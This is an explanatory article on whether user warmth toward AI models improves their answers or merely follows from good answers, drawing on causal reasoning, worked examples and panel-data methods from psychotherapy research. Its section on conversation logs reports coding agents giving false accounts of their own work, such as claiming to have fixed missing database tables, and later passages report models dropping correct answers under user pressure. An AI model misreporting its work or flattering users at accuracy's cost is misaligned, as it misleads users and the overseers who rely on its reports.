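# Does user rapport improve AI output, or follow from it? Separating cause from correlate

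## Why can a friendly conversation and a good answer go together without one causing the other?

Rapport between a person and an AI model is a pattern of warmth and cooperation that lasts across a conversation, rather than a single polite message. Many people who work with large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, believe that rapport improves the models' work. The idea had reached general readers by 2024, when Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* recommended moderate courtesy, partly because it can improve the replies. In a March 2026 survey of 2,000 US office workers who use AI, conducted by Talker Research for the online school TripleTen, 86% reported saying "please" and "thank you" to it. Several said they did so to get better output, but the firm didn't publish how many.

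In *The Rapport Paradox*, the programmer Kenneth Reitz claims that "building rapport with AI produces better output". Reitz counts a conversational tone, treating the model as a collaborator, and explaining who you are and how you think as part of rapport. Reitz calls the improvement measurable but includes no measurements in the essay. Reitz also concedes that people who treat the model as a thinking partner ask better questions, supply more context and push back when something is wrong. Any of these habits could improve the answers even if the friendly tone had no effect.

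Reports of the opposite experience are easy to find, such as Tom's Guide's *I stopped being polite to ChatGPT — and my answers finally became useful*. More anecdotes would not settle the question, because someone who wrote warmly and got a good answer never saw how the same request would have been answered in a flat tone. Users also judge the answers themselves, so their mood may affect their judgment, and they can mistake a flattering reply for a good one. Psychotherapy researchers face a similar problem, since patients who get on with their therapist tend to improve, but they may like the therapist because they are improving.

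### How one turn feeds the next

A language model generates each reply from the whole text of the conversation so far. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for Claude, explains that the input at each turn is all the previous history plus the new user message, and that the reply then becomes part of the next turn's input. The input also includes standing instructions from the developer and results from tools such as web search. So a friendly remark or a mistake by the model at the start of a conversation is still part of the input ten turns later.

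A model's earlier replies can introduce mistakes into later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using one data-plotting method and later asked to switch to another. With the old reply still in the conversation, the model copied a setting from the first method into the second and introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was removed. The effect is uneven, though, and Huang and colleagues judged 36.4% of user messages after the first to be answerable on their own. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 conversations and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept the users' messages exactly as recorded, so this figure excludes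 any effect an early answer has on a later one through the user's reaction.

W_t is user warmth at turn t, meaning how friendly, polite or appreciative the user's message is, as scored from its text. Q_t is output quality at turn t, meaning how good the model's reply to that message is. Each message comes before its reply, so a conversation runs W_1, Q_1, W_2, Q_2, and so on.

Output quality has three parts, which need separate scores. Helpfulness is how well the reply does the job the user set. Honesty is whether the reply is truthful and avoids misleading the user. Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that sacrifices accuracy or sound judgement, so a high score for it is bad. If warm users got more agreeable but less accurate replies, a single overall score might not change, and the users might well report an improvement.

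The effect of interest is the change in Q_t from altering only the warmth of the message, with the history, the request and the information in it held fixed. In symbols, it is the average of Q_t(warm) − Q_t(neutral), where the brackets give the tone of the message. In ordinary use, a message is sent in only one tone, so only one of the two replies exists. This definition is narrower than Reitz's claim. If a friendly frame of mind leads someone to add useful background, and the background improves the answer, that person has a good reason to keep the frame of mind. But the warm wording didn't cause the improvement, and a blunt message with the same background would have done as well.

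### Four explanations of the same correlation

Suppose warm messages and good answers turn up together in a large set of conversations. At least four arrangements of cause and effect could explain this, and each can be drawn as a small diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

The popular claim that warmth improves output can be drawn as a single arrow, W_2 → Q_2. Reitz proposes that a collaborative tone resembles the thoughtful exchanges in the model's training text, so the model continues in kind. Nathan Bos, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, similarly guessed to Scientific American that polite wording may steer a model towards material from more courteous and probably more credible parts of the internet. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that the effect exists. Testing that requires experiments that set the tone deliberately.

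A good answer can make the user's next message warmer (Q_1 → W_2). This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. A user whose program finally runs writes "perfect, thank you so much", and anyone scoring that message from its text will mark it as warm, although the thanks are partly a judgment of the previous reply. Averaging the scores over whole conversations will therefore make the ones with good answers look friendly, even if the user's tone has no effect on the model's output.

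In a third arrangement, some stable trait of the user or the task affects both warmth and quality, and neither affects the other: W_2 ← trait → Q_2. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Careful writing is a likely one. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude and found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, in about half of them. Among those, they traced 18.8% to a vague request alone and another 42.0% to a vague request that the model then misread. People who write careful requests should therefore get better answers, and if they are also more polite, courtesy will appear to improve the answers. The task can also be a confounder. In the same data, conversations about high-stakes work averaged 12.4 turns, against 6.5 for trivial tasks, and the requests were about a fifth more specific.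 A task that affects how long people talk and how precisely they write could easily affect their tone too, though these figures don't measure tone.

The remaining possibility is that something changes during the conversation and affects both its tone and the quality of the answers. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give the example of a traveller who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records the opposite. Every flight it then proposes is wrong, however the traveller phrases the next message, and these bad replies presumably wear down the traveller's patience and make the tone less friendly. Tone and quality can also decline together if each simply drifts over time. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites a controlled experiment with a sample of 1,684 in which users' politeness declined over a session. Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*,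 put real patients' questions and follow-ups to five models, and all five scored worse on the third question than on the first. The two declines come from different studies of different people. If both occurred in the same conversations, early turns would be polite and good and late turns curt and poor, even if neither decline caused the other. Comparing a user only with that same user's average removes differences between people, but not this kind of drift.

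All four explanations can operate in the same conversation, so the practical question is how much of the correlation comes from warmth improving the output.

### A worked example in which warmth does nothing

Suppose there are 1,000 two-turn conversations. Half concern easy tasks, which the model answers well 90% of the time, and half concern hard tasks, which it answers well 50% of the time. These rates are the same at both turns and whatever the user's tone, so warmth has no effect on the quality of the answers. The first answer doesn't itself affect the second either. After the first answer, the user replies warmly in 60% of cases if the answer was good and in 10% if it was bad.

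The easy tasks produce 450 good first answers and 50 bad ones, and the hard tasks produce 250 of each. Warm messages follow 270 of the good answers on easy tasks and 150 of those on hard tasks, plus 5 and 25 of the bad ones. Of these 450 warm messages, 275 are about easy tasks and 175 are about hard ones. The expected number of good second answers after them is 90% of 275 plus 50% of 175, which is 335, or 74.4%. The other 550 conversations contain 225 easy tasks and 325 hard ones, so the same calculation gives 365 good second answers, or 66.4%.

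| First answer | User's next message | Conversations | On easy tasks | Good second answers | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Warm | 420 | 270 | 318 | 75.7% |
| Good | Not warm | 280 | 180 | 212 | 75.7% |
| Bad | Warm | 30 | 5 | 17 | 56.7% |
| Bad | Not warm | 270 | 45 | 153 | 56.7% |
| Either | Warm | 450 | 275 | 335 | 74.4% |
| Either | Not warm | 550 | 225 | 365 | 66.4% |

An analyst with only the last two rows would see warm messages followed by better answers, by a margin of eight percentage points. Because the warmth came first in every one of those conversations, the second answer can't have caused it, but the two could still share a common cause. Here that cause is the difficulty of the task, which affects the second answer directly and the user's tone through the first answer (W_2 ← Q_1 ← difficulty → Q_2). A warm message suggests that the first answer was good and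 the task was easy, so the second answer is likely to be good too.

The gap disappears in the upper rows, which compare conversations whose first answers were equally good. When the first answer was good, the second is good 75.7% of the time, whether or not the user's message was warm. When the first answer was bad, the figure is 56.7% either way. Once the first answer is fixed, the user's tone in this example is random and carries no further information about the task, so the analyst doesn't need to know which tasks were hard. The same comparison would also account for any direct effect of the first answer on the second, since both groups would have started from equally good answers.

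Difficulty of this kind is easy to mistake for cause and effect in real data. In the example, a bad answer follows a bad one 43.3% of the time and a good one 24.3% of the time, although no answer affects any other. Munnangi and Savage found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta: wrong replies followed wrong ones 40.9% of the time and correct ones 22.0% of the time. Across the five models they tested, the rates were 35–44% after a wrong reply and 6–22% after a correct one. They describe this as errors compounding. Yet when they replaced the models' earlier replies with answers from verified physicians, most of the decline over the course of a conversation remained, because the follow-up questions were harder. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 points out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third with its own replies in place, and to 50.0 with the physicians'. The swap tested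 the decline, not the clustering of errors, so some compounding may be real, but differences in difficulty alone could produce a gap as large as Llama's.

Adjusting for the quality of the first answer works only if that quality is measured well. Suppose a scorer mislabels one first answer in five at random. Among conversations whose first answer is labelled good, the second answer is good 75.4% of the time after a warm message and 72.0% otherwise. Among those labelled bad, the figures are 71.5% and 60.6%, a wider gap than the original one. This happens because the user's tone gives information about the first answer that the label lacks. Of the first answers labelled bad, 78% were in fact good when the user responded warmly, against 21% when the user did not. Averaged over all the conversations, the adjustment removes less than a quarter of the original gap.

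An error rate of one in five is plausible. When Shao and colleagues first compared a model's labels with their own for features such as how much was at stake in a task, the labels matched 56% of the time. They rewrote the instructions until all the labels matched, but they checked this on the same small samples of ten conversations per feature.

Scoring every first answer correctly would not remove the false effect if the task's difficulty also affected the user's tone directly. Suppose users respond warmly to 70% of good answers on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, perhaps because hard tasks make people tense. Among conversations whose first answer was correctly scored as good, the second answer is then good 78.6% of the time after a warm message and 70.8% of the time otherwise. That gap is almost as large as the original false effect, and the analyst would have to measure difficulty itself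 to remove it.

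## Do users become warmer after good answers?

The false effect in the worked example depended on users writing warmly far more often after good answers than after bad ones, so it matters how strongly real users react to answer quality. Logs of ordinary conversations record these reactions, but a hard task can both lead to a bad answer and irritate the user. An experimenter can avoid that problem by controlling answer quality.

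### Reactions in conversation logs

Coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands on their own, offer a useful test because users can often see whether the work succeeded. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions between developers and these agents, collected from public code repositories. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Pushback included corrections, rejections of the work and reports that it had failed.

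Pushback can be friendly, though. Under the labelling instructions, a user's change of mind also counts as a correction, even if nothing was wrong with the agent's work. The labels are rough because the language model that assigned them matched human judgments of whether a message was pushback in 79% of test cases. The pushback rate also varied with the task, reaching 74% for work on user interfaces. Some of the worst failures are probably missing, because the logs don't capture sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely.

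*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used the same logs to study agents' false or unsupported claims about their own work. In one case, an agent said it had fixed missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The researchers included a case only if the user challenged the claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They selected 849 English messages from users in these cases, had a language model label the emotion in each, and reviewed the labels. Of these messages, 342 (40.3%) expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 152 (17.9%) in a comparison set of the same size.

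Yang and colleagues drew the comparison messages at random from other sessions. They applied the same selection rules and labelling procedure to both sets, but didn't match them for type of task or how well the work was going. They also didn't check the comparison sessions for false reports. Many probably contained some, since 37.2% of reports in a separate random sample of 435 from the logs included at least one unfaithful claim. False reports in the comparison sessions would make the gap between the two sets look smaller than it is.

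The choice of cases has the opposite effect, since every case had to include a challenge from the user. Yang and colleagues' totals imply that users were dissatisfied in 139 (74%) of the 188 messages that made the first challenge. Without those 188 messages, the dissatisfied share falls to 30.7%, which is still 12.8 percentage points above the comparison set. False reports may explain part of the remaining gap, but so may software that was still broken, or a tendency for people who challenge agents to be blunter. The figures also cover only dissatisfaction, so they don't show whether users thank agents for accurate reports.

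Some of the dissatisfied messages contained useful information. One user complained that a feature was still broken after a fresh build and a test with new data, which gave the agent a specific failure to investigate. A curt message like that could lead to a better next answer than a friendly message without the details. An analyst studying such logs could therefore miss a real benefit of warmth, or even conclude that coldness helps.

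*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured positive and negative tone in messages from a sample of 372 Google developers to the company's internal coding assistant. A language model scored every message after the first in each conversation. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% were positive. One of the positive messages began "Thanks, that fixed the build error", which is the kind of reaction we would expect if good answers make users warmer.

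The imbalance suggests that people at work complain after a bad answer but move on after a good one. Nam and colleagues plausibly suggest that users may need to clarify a request to get a better reply, but usually don't need to give praise. If so, most "warm" conversations in such data may be ones in which nothing went wrong. But when the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with only 75% of the neutral labels, so many mildly warm or cold messages may have gone uncounted.

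Nam and colleagues also found that negative conversations lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. They treat length as a sign that the user is struggling, and repeated failures could well make a conversation both long and unpleasant. But part of the difference may arise because longer conversations have more chances to include a negative message. If every message after the first had an 8% chance of being negative, whatever the assistant did, a ten-turn conversation would have a 53% chance of containing at least one negative message, compared with 22% for a four-turn conversation. Because most messages are neutral and the conversation's score is an average, one negative message is often enough to make that score negative.

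People sometimes become warmer after bad answers. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates. It found that politeness clustered around high-stakes requests and attempts to recover from a failure, and that students often became more polite after an error. When ChatGPT repeatedly got a logic question wrong, one student patiently presented it again and reassured the model, "there is no issue tho". Other students became more forceful, as in "i said its A, so say that".

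Ammari and colleagues don't report how often politeness followed good and bad answers, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison of rates. It does raise a problem for any warmth score that includes politeness, because the patient student's messages would count as warm even though they followed failures. If some users become politer after a bad answer and others ruder, the average could change little even when individual users react strongly.

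### Experiments that control the answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to AI advisors with different track records. Participants first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of these questions with an advisor instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a helpful AI always argued for the correct answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, the AI always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to the AI's answer.

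The clearest test for ordinary assistants is the fourth experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 and showed participants the correct answer after each conversation. Participants switched to the helpful AI's answer 90% of the time and to the mixed AI's answer 55% of the time. Random assignment makes it unlikely that harder questions or more courteous participants caused a gap that large. When other people played the advisor, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

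| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | After a helpful AI | After a mixed AI | After an unhelpful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The table gives the share of participants who adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation. The overall levels differ partly because the researchers chose the final question differently. In the third experiment, for example, they used the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence.

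The track record made no detectable difference when participants didn't see the correct answers. In the second experiment, an AI that had argued for four wrong answers in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. People can only react to quality they notice, so answer quality should affect users' warmth more in programming, where a bad answer often produces an error message, than in questions about history or health, where a mistake may never be noticed. This is an inference from experiments on trust, in which the researchers didn't measure the tone of participants' messages.

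Trust and warmth don't always occur together. A user may follow an assistant's advice but write to it curtly, or thank it and ignore the advice. The closest measure of warmth in these experiments is how likeable participants rated the advisor. In the first experiment, they rated the unhelpful AI less likeable than the others. In the third, they rated helpful advisors more likeable, but only if they had seen the correct answers. In the fourth, Jones and colleagues report that a helpful record raised GPT-5's ratings for persuasiveness and reliability, but they report no gain in likeability.

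These ratings came at the end of the experiment, so they don't measure whether participants' messages became warmer during it. But Jones and colleagues have released the transcripts. Because the experiment randomized the accuracy of the earlier answers, scoring participants' messages for warmth would directly test Q_1 → W_2.

The assistant's tone could also influence the user's tone, whatever the quality of the answer. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Style* with a chatbot that guided people across a map to an embassy. They randomly assigned each person to a friendly or a direct version, both of which described the same route. People were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot and more often completed the task with it, but there were only limited signs that they adopted the chatbot's style, and only in particular features of their wording.

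The friendly version differed in more than tone. It also repeated instructions when people seemed confused and remarked on the surroundings. The exchanges were short and practical, and people might copy an assistant's tone more in a long personal conversation. Still, users can evidently feel better about a conversation without writing much more warmly, so a warmth score based on their messages would miss most of that change.

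### When the user's reaction is the measure of quality

Nam and colleagues treated the tone of each message as a possible measure of the quality of the reply before it, so that a company could find conversations worth examining. They didn't set out to test whether good answers make users warmer. Tone and rating were significantly related in the 32 cases where a developer had also clicked thumbs up or thumbs down and the message wasn't neutral, which gives some support for using tone this way.

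The same score can't be used to test whether warmth improves quality, because it replaces Q_1 with W_2. If a good answer just means one followed by a warm message, "Good answers make users warmer" is true by definition. "Warm messages get better answers" then means only that one warm message tends to follow another, which would be true of anyone with a consistently friendly style.

Suppose half of all users write warmly in 30% of their messages and the other half in 10%, regardless of what the model does. Of 1,000 users, on average 200 will send a warm first message, 150 from the friendlier half and 50 from the other. Of those 200, 50 (25%) will also send a warm second message. Of the 800 whose first message wasn't warm, 150 (about 19%) will send a warm second message. An analyst who treated the second message as a score for the model's reply would conclude that warmth had improved the answers,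 even if the model had given every user the same reply.

The overlap can be harder to spot when the user's reaction is only one part of a score. Baumann and colleagues had a language model read each full coding conversation and rate the session's success from 0 to 100. They told it to consider whether the agent had completed the task and whether the code appeared correct, but also listed thanks and approval as signs of a good user experience. Friendly users would therefore tend to get higher success scores for the same work, which would account for part of any correlation between warmth and success.

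A scorer can avoid this problem by judging the answer without seeing the user's response. The score can still be wrong, but a "thank you" in the next message can't raise it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of the work before it, without seeing the user's later challenges. Measured against human annotations, the detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

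### Why approval is a poor guide to accuracy

Even sincere approval may be weak evidence that an answer was correct. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth, a baseline, had no extra instructions. All four scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test that put no pressure on the model.

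The versions differed sharply on a second test, in which a user repeatedly argued against the model's answers. The objective version finished with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. People rated the objective version lower for respect and satisfaction than any other version. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the baseline, and people trusted it less than the baseline.

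A company that ranked these assistants by user satisfaction would put the one that best resisted pressure last. This doesn't show that people preferred false answers, because the accuracy scores came from factual questions and the satisfaction ratings came from discussions of opinion. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, not just its willingness to disagree, and people may have disliked the tone.

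More sycophancy didn't keep winning more approval either. The ratings of the two sycophantic versions didn't differ significantly from the baseline's, even though those versions were much less accurate under pressure. Naveed and Fain point out that the baseline was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one set of questions. In a separate study of 198 people revising emails with the model's feedback, the quality of the final drafts also didn't differ detectably between versions.

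Helpfulness, honesty and sycophancy may affect the user's next message differently. A working program is easy to notice and may earn thanks. A false statement may not change the user's tone if the user never discovers the error, just as undiscovered errors didn't affect trust in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Flattery may please people whether or not the answer is good, and Jones and colleagues found that it was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion. If a user grows warmer over a conversation, an analyst therefore can't assume that the answers were improving, because the model may have been growing more agreeable instead.

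## How does a lagged within-person analysis work, and where does it go wrong?

Psychotherapy researchers can't easily run an experiment to settle whether a good relationship with the therapist helps patients improve or follows from improvement, because they would have to deliberately give some patients a poor one. Instead, they often measure the same patients at every session and use the order of events to work out what leads to what. Falkenström, Finkel and colleagues (2017) explain the method in *Dynamic Models of Individual Change in Psychotherapy Process Research*, using records from Swedish primary care. Before each session, patients completed a questionnaire about their symptoms over the past week. Right after the session, they rated the working alliance, meaning the bond between therapist and patient together with their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy.

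S_t is the symptom score before session t, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms, and A_t is the alliance rating after that session. The order of measurement is therefore S_1, A_1, S_2, A_2, and so on. The researchers want to know whether a better alliance in one session reduces symptoms by the next (A_t → S_{t+1}).

### Building the analysis step by step

The table contains invented scores for two patients. Ana's alliance ratings average 5 and her symptom scores average 12. Ben's averages are 3 and 20.

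| Patient | Session | Alliance | Alliance minus own mean | Symptoms at next session | Symptoms minus own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | −1 | 13 | +1 |
| Ana | 2 | 6 | +1 | 11 | −1 |
| Ana | 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 | +1 |
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 0 | 11 | −1 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | +1 | 19 | −1 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | −1 | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | −1 | 22 | +2 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | +1 | 19 | −1 |

If we fit one line to all eight pairs of raw scores, each extra point of alliance goes with 2.7 fewer points of symptoms. Most of that slope comes from the difference between Ana and Ben. Ana may have an easier temperament, which helps her both get on with therapists and recover.

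Person-mean centring removes this explanation by subtracting each patient's own average from that patient's scores. The products of each alliance deviation and the symptom deviation beside it add up to −6, and the squared alliance deviations add up to 6, so the new slope is −6/6, or −1. When Ana or Ben rates the alliance one point above their own usual level, their next symptom score tends to be one point below its usual level.

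The algebra shows why this works. Suppose a patient's symptoms follow

S_{t+1} = α + βA_t + e_{t+1}

where α stands for everything stable about the patient, β is the effect of the alliance, and e is whatever else happened that week. Averaging over the patient's sessions gives S̄ = α + βĀ + ē, where the bars mark averages. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

S_{t+1} − S̄ = β(A_t − Ā) + (e_{t+1} − ē)

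The α has cancelled out, so personality, intelligence, the therapist's skill and the clinic's culture can no longer produce a false effect, even if nobody measured them, as long as their influence on symptoms stays constant.

Within-person and between-person effects can have opposite signs. *To center or not to center?* (Hamaker and Grasman, 2015) gives the example of typing. A person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual, but fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice.

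The table already includes a time lag, since it pairs each alliance rating with symptoms at the next session. Next week's symptoms can't have caused this week's rating, but a patient who has had a good week may rate the therapist more generously and then go on to have another good week. As with the first answers in the easy-and-hard-task example, the remedy is to adjust for the outcome's own past:

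S_{t+1} = α + ρS_t + βA_t + e_{t+1}

The new term, ρ, measures how much symptoms carry over from one session to the next. β is now based on comparing sessions that began with the same level of symptoms, so earlier improvement can no longer be mistaken for an effect of the alliance.

This equation assumes that carryover is real. Falkenström and colleagues describe one way it could happen, in which depressed people become passive, miss rewarding activities and so stay depressed. Alternatively, one underlying illness could produce all of a patient's scores without any score affecting the next, and α alone would then account for the similarity between scores. Falkenström and colleagues advise adding past symptoms to the equation only if there is a good theoretical reason to expect carryover, because the extra term causes a serious statistical problem.

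The equation still covers only one direction. A cross-lagged model adds a second equation, in which earlier symptoms predict the later alliance:

A_{t+1} = κ + φA_t + γS_t + v_{t+1}

Here κ is the patient's stable alliance level, φ is the carryover in alliance and γ is the effect of symptoms on it. Estimating both equations together lets the analyst avoid assuming that influence runs only from alliance to symptoms. If improvement makes patients warmer towards their therapists but the alliance doesn't affect symptoms, γ should differ from zero and β should not.

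### The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model

Researchers now often combine these steps in a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It splits each score into the average for that session across all patients, the patient's stable level and a temporary deviation:

S_t = m_t + B + s_t

A_t = n_t + C + a_t

The session averages are m_t and n_t. B and C are the random intercepts, meaning the stable amounts by which this patient differs from others in symptoms and alliance. The lagged effects connect only the deviations, s and a:

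s_{t+1} = ρs_t + βa_t + u_{t+1}

a_{t+1} = φa_t + γs_t + v_{t+1}

*Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* calls the stable parts "trait-like" and the deviations "state-like". If β were −0.5, a patient whose alliance was one point above its usual level would tend to have symptoms at the next session half a point lower than the patient's usual and current symptoms would predict. The model allows B and C to be correlated, since patients with milder symptoms may tend to have better alliances. It also allows the leftover errors u and v to be correlated, in case something that week affected both scores.

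Cross-lagged effects are usually small, so even a modest error in the method can create a finding or hide one. *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes* used this model to relate the emotional tone of messages in text-based therapy to clients' symptoms. Its benchmarks were 0.03 for a small effect, 0.07 for a medium one and 0.12 for a large one.

### Dynamic panel bias

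Person-mean centring biases the estimate when the analyst also predicts the outcome from its own past values. Suppose a patient's symptoms vary at random from week to week. If one of five weekly scores is 4 points above the patient's average, the other four must be 1 point below it on average. After centring, a bad week therefore predicts that the next will be slightly better than usual, with a slope of −1/4, even though no week affects another.

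The same thing happens when there is some carryover. Leaving the alliance out for simplicity, the equation is S_t = α + ρS_{t−1} + e_t, and centring turns it into

S_{t−1} − mean of lagged scores → predictor

e_t − ē → error

The mean of the lagged scores includes later sessions as well as earlier ones. Those later scores contain e_t, because a bad week raises that week's score and, through carryover, the scores after it. Subtracting the mean therefore puts a small negative share of e_t into the predictor. Similarly, ē includes the earlier errors that helped produce S_{t−1}, so subtracting it puts a negative share of them into the error. Regression requires the predictor and error to be unrelated, but centring makes them negatively related, so the estimate of ρ is too low. This is called dynamic panel bias, or Nickell bias after the economist Stephen Nickell, who worked out its size in 1981.

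PanelBox's *Nickell Bias & LSDVC Correction*, a guide to a statistics package, gives a simple approximation to the bias:

bias ≈ −(1 + ρ)/(T − 1)

where T is the length of each person's series. If the true carryover is 0.3 and T is 5, the bias is about −1.3/4, or −0.325. The estimate would be about −0.03, and an analyst would conclude that symptoms don't carry over at all. The approximation works best for long series. With an unlimited number of patients, the exact bias is about −0.34 for five scores each and −0.27 for five pairs of consecutive scores, which takes six scores.

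The bias is worse in very short series. *IV and Dynamic Panel Data Models*, a set of course notes, shows that with three scores per person and no carryover, the estimate converges to −0.5. An analyst would wrongly conclude that bad weeks have a strong tendency to be followed by good ones.

Recruiting more people doesn't reduce the bias, because it arises separately within each person's series. In one of Hamaker and Grasman's simulations, the true carryover averaged 0.3 and each person had 20 scores. Centring gave an estimate of about 0.23 with either 20 or 100 people. The larger sample narrowed the 95% confidence interval around the wrong value, so the interval contained the true value only 20% of the time, compared with 76% for the smaller sample. Increasing the number of scores per person to 100 shrank the bias from about −0.07 to −0.01.

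The error also affects the other estimates. *Health expenditure, longevity, and child mortality* notes that the size of the error in those estimates depends on how the other predictors are related to the lagged outcome. This matters for rapport because a patient's alliance rating is likely to be related to the symptoms they had before the session.

### The opposite error without centring

Leaving the lagged outcome uncentred can make its estimated effect too large. Many analysts use a mixed model, which gives each patient a random intercept, α, and assumes that α is unrelated to the predictors. But a patient with generally severe symptoms has a high α and therefore a high S_{t−1}, so the assumption is false. The estimated carryover from the previous session can then include some of the patient's stable level. Allison (2015) explains in *Don't Put Lagged Dependent Variables in Mixed Models*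 that the lagged effect usually comes out too large and the other effects too small.

Allison demonstrated the problem using seven years of wage data from 595 people. An ordinary mixed model estimated the effect of last year's wage at 0.87 and found that each extra year of education raised wages by about 1%. A method designed for the problem estimated the effect of last year's wage at 0.41 and that of each year of education at about 4%. The ordinary model's estimate for last year's wage had included much of the effect of education.

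*Dynamic Panel Data Models in Python* shows both errors in employment data from 140 British manufacturing firms. Ordinary regression, which ignored stable differences between firms, gave a carryover of 0.962, while centring gave 0.626. The true figure probably lies between them. But the upward error doesn't always occur. In Hamaker and Grasman's simulations, mixed models with an uncentred lag recovered the true value of 0.3 almost exactly. Their series had at least 20 scores per person, whereas Allison had seven.

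A structural equation model can avoid both errors. It treats α as an unobserved variable that influences every later symptom score, and it estimates how α is related to the first score and to the alliance ratings. The analyst then doesn't have to subtract an average that contains future errors or assume that α is unrelated to past symptoms. *Time-lagged panel models in psychotherapy process and mechanisms of change research* (Falkenström, 2024) recommends this approach for therapy data.

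Ecologists tested a similar model on simulated data in *Cross-lags and the unbiased estimation of life-history and demographic parameters*. It gave unbiased estimates from very short series, but only when it analysed several series together and included both the lagged effect between the variables and the stable differences between subjects. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (2024) instead calculates the bias and subtracts it, using a correction designed for a small, fixed number of measurements.

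### The Swedish data under different models

The Swedish dataset included 1,095 patients, and Falkenström and colleagues analysed their first ten sessions. Many patients came only a few times. The basic model used 3,301 observations from 815 courses of therapy, or about four per course, so dynamic panel bias was a serious risk.

| Model | Includes past symptoms? | Detrended? | Effect of alliance on next-session symptoms | Standard error |
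|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic centred model | No | No | −1.32 | 0.12 |
| Basic model with past symptoms added | Yes, without correcting the bias | No | −0.89 | 0.12 |
| Structural equation model | Yes | No | −1.30 | 0.05 |
| Structural equation model with feedback to later alliance | Yes | No | −1.42 | 0.06 |
| Basic centred model | No | Yes | −0.47 | 0.12 |
| Structural equation model | Yes | Yes | −0.39 | 0.14 |

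In the basic model, an alliance one point above the patient's own average was associated with a symptom score 1.32 points lower at the next session. Adding past symptoms as an ordinary predictor shrank the estimated effect by about a third, to −0.89. The structural equation model also adjusted for past symptoms but gave an estimate of −1.30, which suggests that dynamic panel bias caused most of the shrinkage. An analyst unaware of that bias might have concluded that earlier improvement explained a third of the apparent benefit.

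The estimated carryover in symptoms rose from 0.21 in the faulty model to 0.33 in the structural equation model, as we would expect after removing a downward bias. The change in the alliance effect is harder to explain. The fall from −1.32 to −0.89 implies that patients with worse symptoms than usual tended to give lower alliance ratings that week. If so, attributing more of the next score to past symptoms should make the alliance effect smaller, not larger. Other differences between the models must therefore have contributed, and the models also used somewhat different samples. The gap between −0.89 and −1.30 shows how much the choice of model can matter, but it doesn't measure dynamic panel bias alone.

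The estimate in the fourth row allows for symptoms affecting the alliance at all later sessions. If a bad week damages the relationship for some time, later alliance ratings will be correlated with earlier errors in the symptom equation. Allowing for this made the effect slightly larger, so this kind of reverse causation doesn't seem to explain the result.

All these figures are averages over the sessions. When Falkenström and colleagues let the effect vary from session to session, it grew almost steadily, from −1.22 between the first two sessions to −1.52 between the ninth and tenth.

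### Trends, and the case for and against removing them

Centring removes a person's average but not a steady change over time. Suppose a patient's alliance ratings rise from 2 to 3, 4 and 5, and the symptom scores at the following sessions fall from 18 to 16, 14 and 12. The centred slope is −2. Each improvement in the alliance may have reduced the symptoms, but the scores would fit equally well if the patient had found a partner, recovered steadily for that reason and grown fonder of the therapist at the same time.

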